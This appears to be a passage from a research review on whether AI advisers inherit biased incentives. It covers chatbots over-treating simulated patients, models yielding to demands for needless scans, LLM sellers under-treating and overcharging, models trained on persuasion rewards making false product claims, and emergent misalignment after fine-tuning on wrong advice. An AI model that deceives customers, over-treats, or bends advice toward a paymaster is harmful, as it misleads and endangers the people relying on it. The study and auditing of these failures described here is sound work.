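In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. The models made such unsupported claims even though they were instructed to be truthful. Real people also preferred pitches from the Llama trained on pitches and comments, choosing them over the untrained Llama's in 520 of El and Zou's 925 comparisons (56%).

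The sales results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, equal to about 3 more misleading pitches in 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained Llama's pitches. Qwen had the larger relative increases in misrepresentation, but its sales barely rose.

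A second experiment gives clearer evidence. El and Zou replaced the customers' life stories with demographic profiles, such as age and income. With these profiles, the Llama model trained on pitches and comments won 57% of its contests, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, a larger change than the variation between repeated checks. Similar experiments with election messages and social media posts gave mixed results. Populist language increased with both audiences, but false claims in election messages did not increase on average with the second audience.

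The misrepresentation in these experiments came from rewarding the model for persuading customers who could not check its claims. No conflicted expert supplied the training data, so this is not inherited bias as defined here. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented details, which might reduce the effect.

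## What current language models show: excess treatment and self-serving advice

Researchers who test a commercial chatbot can rarely see its training data, so they cannot calculate how much bias it inherited, as they could with invented records. They can instead compare how much unnecessary treatment the chatbot and doctors recommend for the same cases. In most of these comparisons, the chatbots recommend more unnecessary treatment than the doctors do.

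### The same two illnesses, with a chatbot as the doctor

The earlier study of overuse in western China sent out actors who described asthma or unstable angina. Two of its researchers later helped test ERNIE Bot 3.5, a free chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, on the same illnesses. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025), trained actors described their symptoms to the chatbot and answered its questions from a script. The researchers combined six patient characteristics, such as age, wealth and insurance, in all 64 possible ways and ran each combination three times for each illness, for a total of 384 consultations.

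ERNIE Bot requested at least one unnecessary test in 91.9% of the consultations and recommended at least one unsuitable drug in 57.8%. A supplementary table in the paper gives 85.4% and 60.2%. In February 2025, the researchers also sent actors on 40 visits to primary care physicians in Luohe, China, and ran 40 consultations each with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

| | Physicians | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
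|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 25% | 77% | 93% | 100% |
| At least one correct drug | 10% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of tests | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Average number of drugs | 0.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| At least one unsuitable drug | 20% | 58% | 68% | 60% |

The physicians missed the diagnosis in three quarters of visits and usually failed to prescribe a drug that would have helped, so their lower rates of excess treatment are not a sign of good medicine. A doctor who sends an asthma patient home with nothing cannot prescribe an unsuitable drug. The chatbots under-treated far less often than the physicians did, but they over-treated far more often.

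*Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians*, a larger field experiment in the same province, used the same two illnesses and produced similar gaps. In its analysis excluding each actor's first physician visit and last chatbot consultation of the day, ChatGPT-4o was 43 percentage points more likely than the physicians to request an unnecessary test and 47 points more likely to recommend an unsuitable drug. For DeepSeek R1, the differences were 48 and 39 points.

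The size of such a gap depends heavily on which doctors the chatbots are compared with. Physicians ordered unnecessary tests in 33% of the visits in this province, 6% in a nationwide sample, and 55% in the earlier study in western China. The chatbots exceeded all three rates. Whether a particular test counts as unnecessary may also depend on the researchers' checklist. For asthma, the later experiment's list of recommended tests includes an electrocardiogram or heart ultrasound, while the earlier list has neither.

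These percentages are for chatbots of 2023 to 2025 and may not hold for the models Baidu, OpenAI and DeepSeek have released since.

### Longer lists and needless tests

The chatbots recommend too many unsuitable drugs largely because they name so many drugs. About 18% of the drugs ChatGPT-4o recommended were unsuitable, roughly the same as the physicians' average. But ChatGPT-4o named an average of 5.5 drugs per consultation. If each drug independently had an 18% chance of being unsuitable, about 66% of consultations would include at least one unsuitable drug, close to the 67.5% that Si and colleagues measured.

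Naming a drug also differs from prescribing it. In a conversation that the researchers print in full, ERNIE Bot mistakes asthma for another lung disease and then lists two steroids, two painkillers and two common drugs that open the airways. A doctor would normally pick one of each kind or none. Patients who read such a list have to choose from it themselves, which may be worse than a needless prescription or may do no harm.

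On average, about 15% of the physicians' tests were unnecessary, compared with 44% to 50% of the chatbots'. The chatbots' share was about three times as high for tests, although Si and colleagues describe the chatbots' shares of unnecessary tests and drugs as very comparable to the physicians'. At the physicians' rate, about 44% of ChatGPT-4o's consultations, which averaged 3.65 tests, would have included an unnecessary test, instead of 92.5%.

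### Triage and antibiotics

Asthma and angina both need treatment, so these experiments cannot show whether chatbots send people to a doctor when they could safely stay at home. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written cases, including patients' posts on an internet forum and questions from medical exams. For each case, five models and a group of ten physicians decided separately whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, MedGemma-27B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, all old by the time the results appeared in September 2026.

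Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, but their accuracy varied. On some decisions, the DeepSeek model both recommended unnecessary care and failed to recommend necessary care. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 91.7% of the original cases, compared with 90.5% for the average physician.

These physicians are in one respect a better comparison group than the doctors in Luohe, because they judged strangers' cases on paper and earned nothing from a visit or a scan. Habits from paid practice may still have influenced them. But the correct answer was the one that at least two of three physicians had given. Such a benchmark favours physicians, and it cannot detect over-treatment that most physicians believe in.

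In other tests, a model was more restrained than doctors. Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, reviewed 493 admissions to a hospital in Bucharest. They gave an OpenAI model the details of each case and a summary of local drug resistance, and asked it which antibiotics to start. Broad-spectrum antibiotics act against many kinds of bacteria, and their overuse encourages resistance. By the study's criteria, the doctors prescribed them without adequate reason in 17.0% of admissions, compared with 4.9% for the model.

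The model's narrower choices do not seem to have been less effective. In 158 admissions, laboratory tests later showed which drugs worked against the patient's infection. The model's choice would have worked in 110 of these admissions and the doctors' choice in 97. Antonie and colleagues warn that this subset may not be typical, and that following a rule about antibiotics does not necessarily help patients. They also note that doctors may have good reason to prescribe broadly, because a wrong first antibiotic in a severe infection is associated with higher mortality.

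This experiment provides little evidence about whether the model would treat people who need no treatment, because the researchers included only patients whose doctors had already given them antibiotics. The model recommended no antibiotic in five cases.

The form of the question may partly explain the contrast with the Chinese results. In Bucharest, the model had to choose a treatment for a patient with a documented illness. In the experiment with Chinese medical students, where ChatGPT's advice reduced over-prescribing, each question offered five drugs, only one of them correct. When an actor asks an open question, the chatbot can add a test or drug without dropping another. The triage benchmark also let the model recommend more care without a trade-off, because its three decisions were independent and recommending a scan did not use up a budget.

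### Yielding to patients

A chatbot might recommend too many tests and drugs because patients ask for them. This cannot easily explain the needless tests in China, where the actors kept to scripts that contained no request for tests. It might explain some of the drugs, because the patient asks for drug advice in both conversations that Si and colleagues print, and a chatbot asked for this is unlikely to say that the patient needs no drugs.

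Some models do give in when a patient insists. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a patient who demanded an unnecessary CT scan for a headache, antibiotic for a viral sinus infection or opioid for back pain. Another model played the doctor, with the relevant guideline in its instructions. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges, for example by pleading fear or citing a supposed study. Three other models judged whether the doctor had agreed, and two physicians who checked 95 of the conversations almost always reached the same verdict.

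The researchers tested 19 models in October 2025, with 75 conversations each. Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to the patient's request every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never did. GPT-5 refused every opioid and every antibiotic but agreed to 52% of the CT scans. Across all the models, the scan was granted in 44% of conversations, the antibiotic in 38% and the opioid in 27%. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the dangers of opioids are vivid and widely discussed, whereas the harm from a needless scan is delayed and easy to overlook. The patient's tactic made no clear difference to how often the models agreed.

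Newer models were not consistently firmer. GPT-5 Mini gave in during 47% of conversations, and the older GPT-4.1 Nano during 9%. Peng and colleagues conclude that firmness depends more on how a developer trains its models than on their size. Many of the 19 models have since been replaced, but the spread is still informative. If needless care came mainly from medical writing that all developers use, one would expect the models to differ less. The experiment measures something narrower than over-treatment, though, because a model that refuses a scan when given the guideline may still suggest one unprompted when given no guideline.

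The way a patient writes can affect a model's accuracy even if he asks for nothing in particular. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote their cases in a more emotional or anxious tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. The emotional version reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

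### Fear of missing a disease

Doctors who are penalized for missing an illness have reason to over-treat when they are unsure of the diagnosis. A chatbot faces no such penalty, but it may have learned to over-treat from cautious doctors, or because its developer penalized missed illnesses more severely than false alarms during training.

Uncertainty does not seem to be the main cause of needless tests, because chatbots that gathered more information about the patient did not order fewer of them. Si and colleagues wrote their cases so that the right questions alone would settle the diagnosis. ERNIE Bot covered 20% of the essential questions and examinations on their checklist, ChatGPT-4o covered 53%, and DeepSeek R1 covered 65%, but the latter two ordered needless tests at least as often as ERNIE Bot. ERNIE Bot also covered far more of the checklist for angina than for asthma, yet ordered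 needless tests more often for angina.

However, the physicians had the patient in the room. A chatbot cannot listen to a chest or take a pulse, which is a reason to send patients for some tests.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked more directly whether models weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. In decision theory, a doctor should act when the probability of disease exceeds

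cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a decision-maker should act at any probability above about 5%. If the false alarm is 20 times as bad, she should wait until she is more than 95% sure. The researchers described 768 women to four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5, and asked which were at high risk of diabetes. They stated the relative harms in three phrasings and varied the ratio from 1:20 to 20:1.

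A model that weighed the costs properly would label more women high-risk as missed cases became costlier, and fewer as false alarms became costlier. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing did this. More often, raising the stated cost of either error moved the model's answers in the same direction. Without any stated costs, the smallest Llama model labelled 51% of the women without diabetes high-risk. So a model can raise many false alarms without weighing costs consistently, and telling it that false alarms are costly may not help. These models are small and fairly old, and larger ones may do better.

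General caution is also a poor explanation for a system that over-tests patients with familiar complaints but sends some emergencies home. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies.

### Rewards for thorough answers

Preference learning may also favour longer lists, if raters cannot tell a useful test from a useless one. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that their chatbots put comprehensiveness ahead of appropriateness, partly because no one holds a chatbot to account and partly because its training data may favour exhaustive investigation. Gourabathina and colleagues also point to training for general helpfulness.

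None of them tested this explanation, but it would account for the long lists of drugs and for the better results when the task itself limits the answer. It also fits the scores in the field experiment, which graded each consultation on a four-point scale for matters such as understanding the whole person and finding common ground. In the same analysis, ChatGPT-4o scored 0.73 points higher than the physicians and DeepSeek R1 0.82 points higher, although both ordered many more needless tests. A developer who trained a model on scores like these would have no reason to shorten the list.

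### Inherited practice

The remaining explanation, that chatbots over-treat because the experts they learned from did, is wrong in its simple form, at least for the doctors in these comparisons. The chatbots ordered needless tests in more than 90% of consultations. A model that reproduced the Luohe physicians' decisions would do so in 35%, and one that always chose the most likely course would do so less often.

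But the Luohe physicians did not train ChatGPT, and chatbots learn from textbooks, articles and forum answers as well as from any clinical records. A textbook chapter on chest pain lists every test that might be relevant, while a working doctor orders only a few. A chatbot that copies medical writing could therefore recommend more care than doctors provide. Experts' financial interests may have influenced some of that writing, but the wish to be complete also influenced it.

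The most suggestive evidence is that ERNIE Bot recommended more drugs and tests to patients who said they were well off. It recommended an average of 4.45 drugs and 3.26 tests to these patients, compared with 3.73 drugs and 2.93 tests to those who said they were poor. It also recommended more drugs to patients with more generous insurance (4.28 compared with 3.90), though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Si and colleagues point out that doctors who profit from prescriptions behave in much the same way. A chatbot earns nothing from a richer patient, so it may have learned the pattern from people who did.

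On a kinder reading, the chatbot gives a shorter list to a patient who mentions that money is tight because it takes his budget into account, as a considerate doctor would. The results do not clearly support either reading. The share of consultations with an unsuitable drug was 8 percentage points higher for wealthier patients and the share with an unnecessary test was 4 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance. The difference in the number of tests is also hard to explain, because in both printed conversations ERNIE Bot had already recommended tests before the patient mentioned his finances. If most conversations ran in that order, the patient's wealth can hardly have influenced the number of tests.

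None of these studies varied how the experts who supplied the training examples were paid, or compared models trained on differently paid experts. They show that several chatbots recommended too much treatment, but not how much of the excess, if any, was caused by the experts' pay.

### Language models as sellers

Unlike the medical chatbots, the language models in two other studies stood to gain from their advice. They played sellers in the game of the leaking cooler, with the same values and costs as in Dulleck et al.'s experiment with students. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

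The researchers varied the market rules and the goal in the model's instructions. Some sellers received no goal, while others were told to maximise their own income, treat clients fairly, or maximise the combined income of seller and client. The table shows what the sellers did or planned to do when they met each client only once.

| Goal in the instructions | No protection | Client can see the treatment | Seller must solve the problem |
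|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under-treatment and overcharging | Under-treatment | Overcharging |
| Own income | Under-treatment and overcharging | Under-treatment | Overcharging |
| Fairness | Mostly honest, with some over-treatment by GPT-5.1 | Claude under-treated half the serious cases; GPT-5.1 was mostly honest | Honest |
| Combined income | Mostly honest | Honest | Claude overcharged in 92% of cases; GPT-5.1 was mostly honest |

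Claude's overcharging in the last row follows from its instructions, since a higher price moves money from client to seller without changing the total.

A model selling with no stated goal cheated about as much as one told to enrich itself. Human sellers in the same position were more honest, and in Erlei's own markets only about 30% of them planned to cheat even one of their four clients. But the model's instructions were not neutral even without a stated goal. The researchers told it to find a strategy for playing the game and said there would be no future visits. In most markets, they also said it had no legal duty to solve the problem. A model trained on a lot of economics writing may have responded by playing the selfish expert described in textbooks.

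Clients had some sense of the danger. When they had no protection, 66% were willing to buy from a human seller and 44% to 50% from Claude.

The fraud in these markets was mostly under-treatment and overcharging, so it does not explain why medical chatbots recommend too much. Over-treatment appeared mainly under the fairness goal. Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, where GPT-5.1 sellers with this goal often over-treated. Over-treating evens out what seller and client gain, a motive that Dulleck et al. had suspected in some of the students in their experiment.

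Over 16 rounds in which clients could neither see the treatment nor recognise a seller, Dulleck et al.'s students under-treated 73% of serious cases. GPT-5.1's rate under the same conditions depended heavily on its instructions. It under-treated nearly all serious cases when given no goal or a selfish one, 2% when told to be fair, and 6% when told to maximise combined income. With that last goal, it often charged less than its costs, which no real business could sustain.

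GPT-5.1 also played the clients in these markets, and it did a poor job of protecting their interests. The clients bought whenever prices were low enough and paid little attention to which repair was more profitable for the seller at those prices. In one set of markets, they could recognise selfish sellers from earlier rounds but kept going back to them, and earned about half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market.

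In the "human trained" version of one of Erlei's experiments, Claude received 300 records from markets in which all the sellers and clients were people. The records listed the prices on offer and which seller the client chose, but not what the seller then did. Claude therefore could not have learned honest or dishonest treatment from them, and the experiment did not test inheritance directly. Erlei also put the records in the model's instructions and did not adjust the model itself, so this was not training in the usual sense.

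Claude could learn from the records how to attract clients. In the market where clients could see the treatment, it changed its prices from 4 and 7 to 4 and 8, which earn a seller 2 on either repair. Clients took the equal markups as a reason to trust it, and 67% of them bought, about the same share as bought from human sellers. Claude, whose instructions were to maximise its own income, then chose the cheap repair for everyone, although it would have earned just as much by being honest. The average buyer gained 1 but would have had 1.6 by not buying.

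Real sellers may be able to choose a model's goal. When Erlei gave human experts this choice, the two most popular goals were the expert's own income and the combined income of expert and client. Clients who could see the chosen goal favoured experts who had picked combined income, and the market became much more efficient. These gains disappeared when the goal was hidden.

### Whether bad advice spreads to other behaviour

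Training a model on biased dental records might also change how it behaves outside dentistry. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were computer programs with hidden security flaws, and the model went on to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

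Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and to give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

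Training on wrong advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and training on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

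Another model, o3-mini, also became misaligned on unrelated questions after the researchers trained it with an automatic grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. Training on rewards like this is closer to preference learning than to cloning.

To find out why the effect spreads, Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to make the model write like a character who would give such advice.

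If this account is right, the spread should depend on what sort of character the training examples suggest. Someone who tells drivers to neglect their brakes sounds careless or malicious, but a dentist who fills shallow lesions can sound like an ordinary dentist, especially if she believes in early treatment and her notes give honest reasons. Training on records like hers might make a model prefer doing more, perhaps even in car repairs, without any sign of malice, and the 44 questions would not detect that preference.

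Real records also differ from these data sets because they mix good and bad advice. Every answer in a "wrong" set was wrong, while even a dentist who over-treats a third of minor cases gives sound advice in the others. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect depended on the share that was incorrect. With data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These experiments all used wrong advice rather than advice influenced by a fee, so they are only indirect evidence of how training on conflicted experts' records would affect a model.

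About 200 harmless examples were enough to completely remove the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure programs. But that result comes from the general questions, and a model could answer all of them well while still giving the narrow bad advice it had learned.

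## Detecting inherited bias in the data and in the trained model

A developer checking for inherited bias needs to find out whether the experts' pay caused any decisions in the training records and whether those decisions affected the finished model. Finding one does not establish the other, because a low sampling temperature can keep biased records from affecting a model's advice, and raters who like long lists can lead a model to recommend too much treatment even if its records were sound.

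### Comparing groups of records

An auditor cannot tell from a single record whether a fee influenced it, so they have to compare groups of records. Suppose an insurer raises its fee for fillings in one region but not in another. The share of shallow lesions that dentists fill rises from 25% to 33% in the first region and from 24% to 27% in the second. If the two regions would otherwise have changed alike, the first region's rate would have risen by 3 points without the fee increase, and the increase accounts for the other 5.

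A higher fee may also lead dentists to record shallow lesions as deep, so the auditor should ask someone who doesn't know the fees to grade the x-rays again.

An auditor can compare fee-paid and salaried experts for the same purpose, then use the earlier algebra to estimate how much weight experts give to fees. But the lower treatment rate is not necessarily the right one. Obermeyer points out that doctors and hospitals that order few heart tests skip valuable tests as well as wasteful ones. To find out which decisions were wrong, the auditor has to look at what happened to the patients.

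### Judging decisions by their results

Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this for heart attacks, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, in 2.9% of visits. They counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict a positive test from the information the hospital had when the patient arrived.

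They used the algorithm's predictions only to sort other patients into groups by risk, and then checked what had happened in each group. With this method, called an *outcome test*, they did not have to assume that the algorithm was right and the doctors wrong.

Among patients who had been tested, 1% of tests were positive in the lowest-risk tenth, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth and about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. If a year of life is worth $150,000, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost. The average for all tests was about $90,000 per year of life saved, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have found nothing wrong.

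Untested patients have no test results against which to check the algorithm's predictions. If those predictions were right, 2,738 of the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would have tested positive, ten times the number of positive tests doctors had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible because doctors had information that the algorithm lacked, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When they added ECGs to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients.

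They therefore followed the untested patients for 30 days and counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients and 15.6% in the highest-risk group, which made up 0.15% of them.

The researchers had already excluded visibly frail patients, which makes it less likely that doctors had recognised the danger but judged the remaining patients too frail for treatment. They then looked only at patients who had not even received an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter of the scale, 4.3% of these patients still had an event.

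Differences between hospital shifts provided more direct evidence, because some shifts tested more than others and patients did not choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. Patients as a whole did not clearly benefit from more testing.

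Fees can explain why doctors order needless tests, but not why they fail to test high-risk patients. Suppose a test costs 10 and finding a blockage is worth 100, so testing is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. A doctor who also earns 5 per test would test anyone above 5%, including patients between 5% and 10% who don't need it. The same doctor would still test a patient at 20%, so the fee can't be the reason such a patient goes untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer prove a general version of this result and conclude that doctors must also be misjudging risk. Needless tests could come from fees, misjudgement or both. To separate these causes, an auditor would have to compare how often doctors test similar low-risk patients under different fees.

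The method is harder to apply to fillings. The result of a heart test helps show whether the test was worthwhile, but drilling removes the decay that might have shown whether the tooth could wait. An auditor can still follow the shallow lesions that dentists left alone. If few get worse, most fillings in similar teeth were probably unnecessary, unless the dentists saw something they didn't record.

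### Changing only the fee

The simplest test of a finished model is to give it cases with an agreed right answer, such as a shallow tooth lesion that needs no drilling, and count how often it recommends unnecessary treatment. This measures over-treatment but doesn't identify its cause. The right answers should come from evidence about outcomes, or from experts with no stake in the treatment.

An auditor can test whether money affects a model's advice by presenting each case twice with one detail changed. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes adding a single phrase, such as a statement that the patient has no insurance, to an otherwise identical emergency case. Different advice for an uninsured patient is ambiguous, though, because a considerate adviser might also suggest something cheaper to a patient who has to pay. A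 better test varies the patient's costs and the clinic's earnings separately, as Lu did with doctors in Beijing.

So and Imas (2026) provide a useful template from business in *Loyalty Capture*. In 5,757 trials, they asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from a research programme or marketing campaign. The company's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if income reached a target. In half the trials, income was on course to fall just short, so a cut could secure the bonus. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

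Whoever they reported to, the models recommended larger cuts when income was falling short, which can be reasonable. But the recommended cuts grew by 8.1% of the budget when the models reported to the chief executive and by 4.3% when they reported to the auditor. According to So and Imas, the reporting relationship accounts for this 3.8-point difference. The evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.065, one-sided), though somewhat stronger with the auditor and board conditions pooled.

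Two further checks support their reading. Income had no clear influence on recommendations about an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus. In a follow-up, four of the models reported to the chief executive, and the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points when it was another executive's. But the models differed widely. Five of the original eight clearly responded when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

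In a dental version, the auditor would tell the model in some trials that the clinic earns a fee for each filling, and in others that the clinic receives the same amount whatever the model recommends. If both statements changed the advice equally, the model would be reacting to the mention of money rather than to the incentive.

But a model can have a large inherited bias and still pass this test. If its training records left out how the experts were paid, it will recommend too much treatment at the same rate whatever fee the auditor mentions, because the bias is already in its default advice. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a paired audit found that the models did not reproduce the racial and sex disparities found in human pain assessment, but they disagreed with one another about whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. Changing the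 patient's identity could not show which of these defaults was right.

The test can also indicate inherited bias where there is none. A model may recommend more fillings when the prompt mentions a fee because it learned the association from economics textbooks, or because it tailors its answers to what the clinic would like.

### Training two copies

The most direct way to measure inherited bias is to train two copies of the same model, one on records mostly from fee-paid experts and the other on records from salaried experts. The developer gives both copies the same number of records and a similar mix of cases, then tests them on the same new cases. In the earlier example, where fee-paid experts supplied 80% of the first copy's records, the first copy would over-treat 31% of clients with minor problems and the second would over-treat 15%. The 16-point difference would be inherited bias if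 the experts differed only in how they were paid.

This method can miss bias that both copies share. If the original model learned to over-treat from conflicted experts' articles before it was copied, comparing the copies will reveal little of that bias. Two copies trained on identical records can also differ by chance, so the developer should repeat the training several times. Outsiders usually cannot run this test, because it requires the training records.

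How many test cases does it take to tell 31% from 15%? With separate cases for each copy, a standard approximation gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.31 × 0.69 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.16² ≈ 105 cases per copy.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Giving both copies the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. About 47 are enough if the fee-trained copy over-treats in every case where the other does, plus some others. If their mistakes are unrelated, the auditor needs about 110. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 31% versus 28%, would take far more, about 3,600 separate cases per copy.

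Asking about the same case repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking about more cases. If a model answers ten cases 20 times each, and its answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.8, the 200 answers contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. The pain study therefore recommends counting cases instead of answers and stating the smallest difference the audit could have detected. It also recommends a separate audit for each version in use, since the same model gave different answers with reasoning on than with it off.

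### Four models that over-treat equally

These invented models all over-treat 31% of clients with minor problems, half of whom are insured. The last column compares each model with a copy trained on records from ordinary salaried experts, who over-treat 15% of such clients.

| Source of the over-treatment | Shift when only the insurance or fee changes | Difference from the salaried copy |
|---|---|---|
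| Fee-paid experts, whose records don't show who pays | 0 points | 16 points |
| Fee-paid experts, whose records show who is insured | 20 points (41% and 21%) | 16 points |
| Unusually cautious salaried experts | 0 points | 16 points |
| Ordinary salaried experts, but the clinic tells the model about its fee | 16 points | 0 points without the clinic's instruction |

Cases with known answers would show that all four models over-treat, but not why. The paired audit would miss the first model's inherited bias and flag the fourth, which has none. Comparing copies would not distinguish the first model from the third, whose experts had no financial stake. To tell those two apart, the auditor has to check the records to see whether the experts' advice changed when their pay did.

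### Instruments for measuring biased advice

Travel websites earn different commissions on different hotels and flights. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a test of how strongly a language model's sales message influences a customer. One model, told to maximise commission, recommended travel packages to simulated travellers. A second model played each traveller and rated how the message affected its sense of fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula turned these ratings into a decision to accept or refuse. The same traveller also judged the same package from a plain message that gave the price, the extras and the commission rate.

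With Qwen-14B as the traveller, acceptance was 7.69 percentage points higher after the sales message (*p* = 0.003). Of 143 pairs, 12 changed from refusal to acceptance and one changed the other way. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 3.50 points, based on five pairs that all changed to acceptance. With only five changed pairs, the lowest possible *p* is 0.0625, so this test could not have reached the usual 5% level. In a later run with 270 pairs, the difference was 2.96 points (*p* = 0.008).

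Reporting the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, as Liu suggests a company could, would be misleading because the test used only simulated travellers who were close to accepting. The two messages also differed in length, style and whether they had to disclose the commission, so the gap is not due only to the instruction to earn more. A better comparison would use a message from the same model when told to serve the traveller. TourMart also does not measure whether the model picks a worse package to earn a higher commission, which is the closest equivalent of over-treatment, because the package is the same in both messages.

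*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested honesty with a classic model of biased advice that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, and the client wants to choose an action equal to it. The adviser wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount *b*. If the client believed precise statements, the adviser would exaggerate, so in equilibrium she can credibly make only vague ones. When *b* is 0.12, the most she can convey is whether the number is below or above 0.26. The client then chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. The cutoff is 0.26 because an adviser who sees that number wants the client to choose 0.38, which is equally far from both actions.

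Over 39,569 calls, the eight language models in the test mostly stated the true number plus their bias instead. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The messages therefore contained 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. This range excludes one model because its answers were badly formatted. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

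This is honest only towards a client who knows the bias and can subtract it. Anyone else who hears 0.62 will act on 0.62 when the right number is 0.50. A dental model with the same habit would report every lesion as slightly deeper than it is, so it would rank the lesions correctly but still recommend drilling too many. An auditor who knows the true depths can easily find this constant error, but one who only checks whether the advice is informative will miss it. The models in this test were told their bias, so the test does not show whether they had inherited one.

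The study also shows how auditing software can misread a model's answers. When the researchers told models how many ranges the equilibrium has, some answered with a range or its label, and the planned software misread an answer such as "Interval 7" as the number 7. It rated GPT-5.5 as conveying very little in a condition where 80% of its messages stated an equilibrium range exactly. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages themselves. A program that sorts medical advice into "treat" and "wait" could make similar mistakes.

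In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured both a model's default advice and how much patients' wishes change it. Four models received two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case came with either no stated patient preference or one of twelve, such as putting quality of life before length of life. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

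| Model | Average rating with no preference stated | Average shift, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 |

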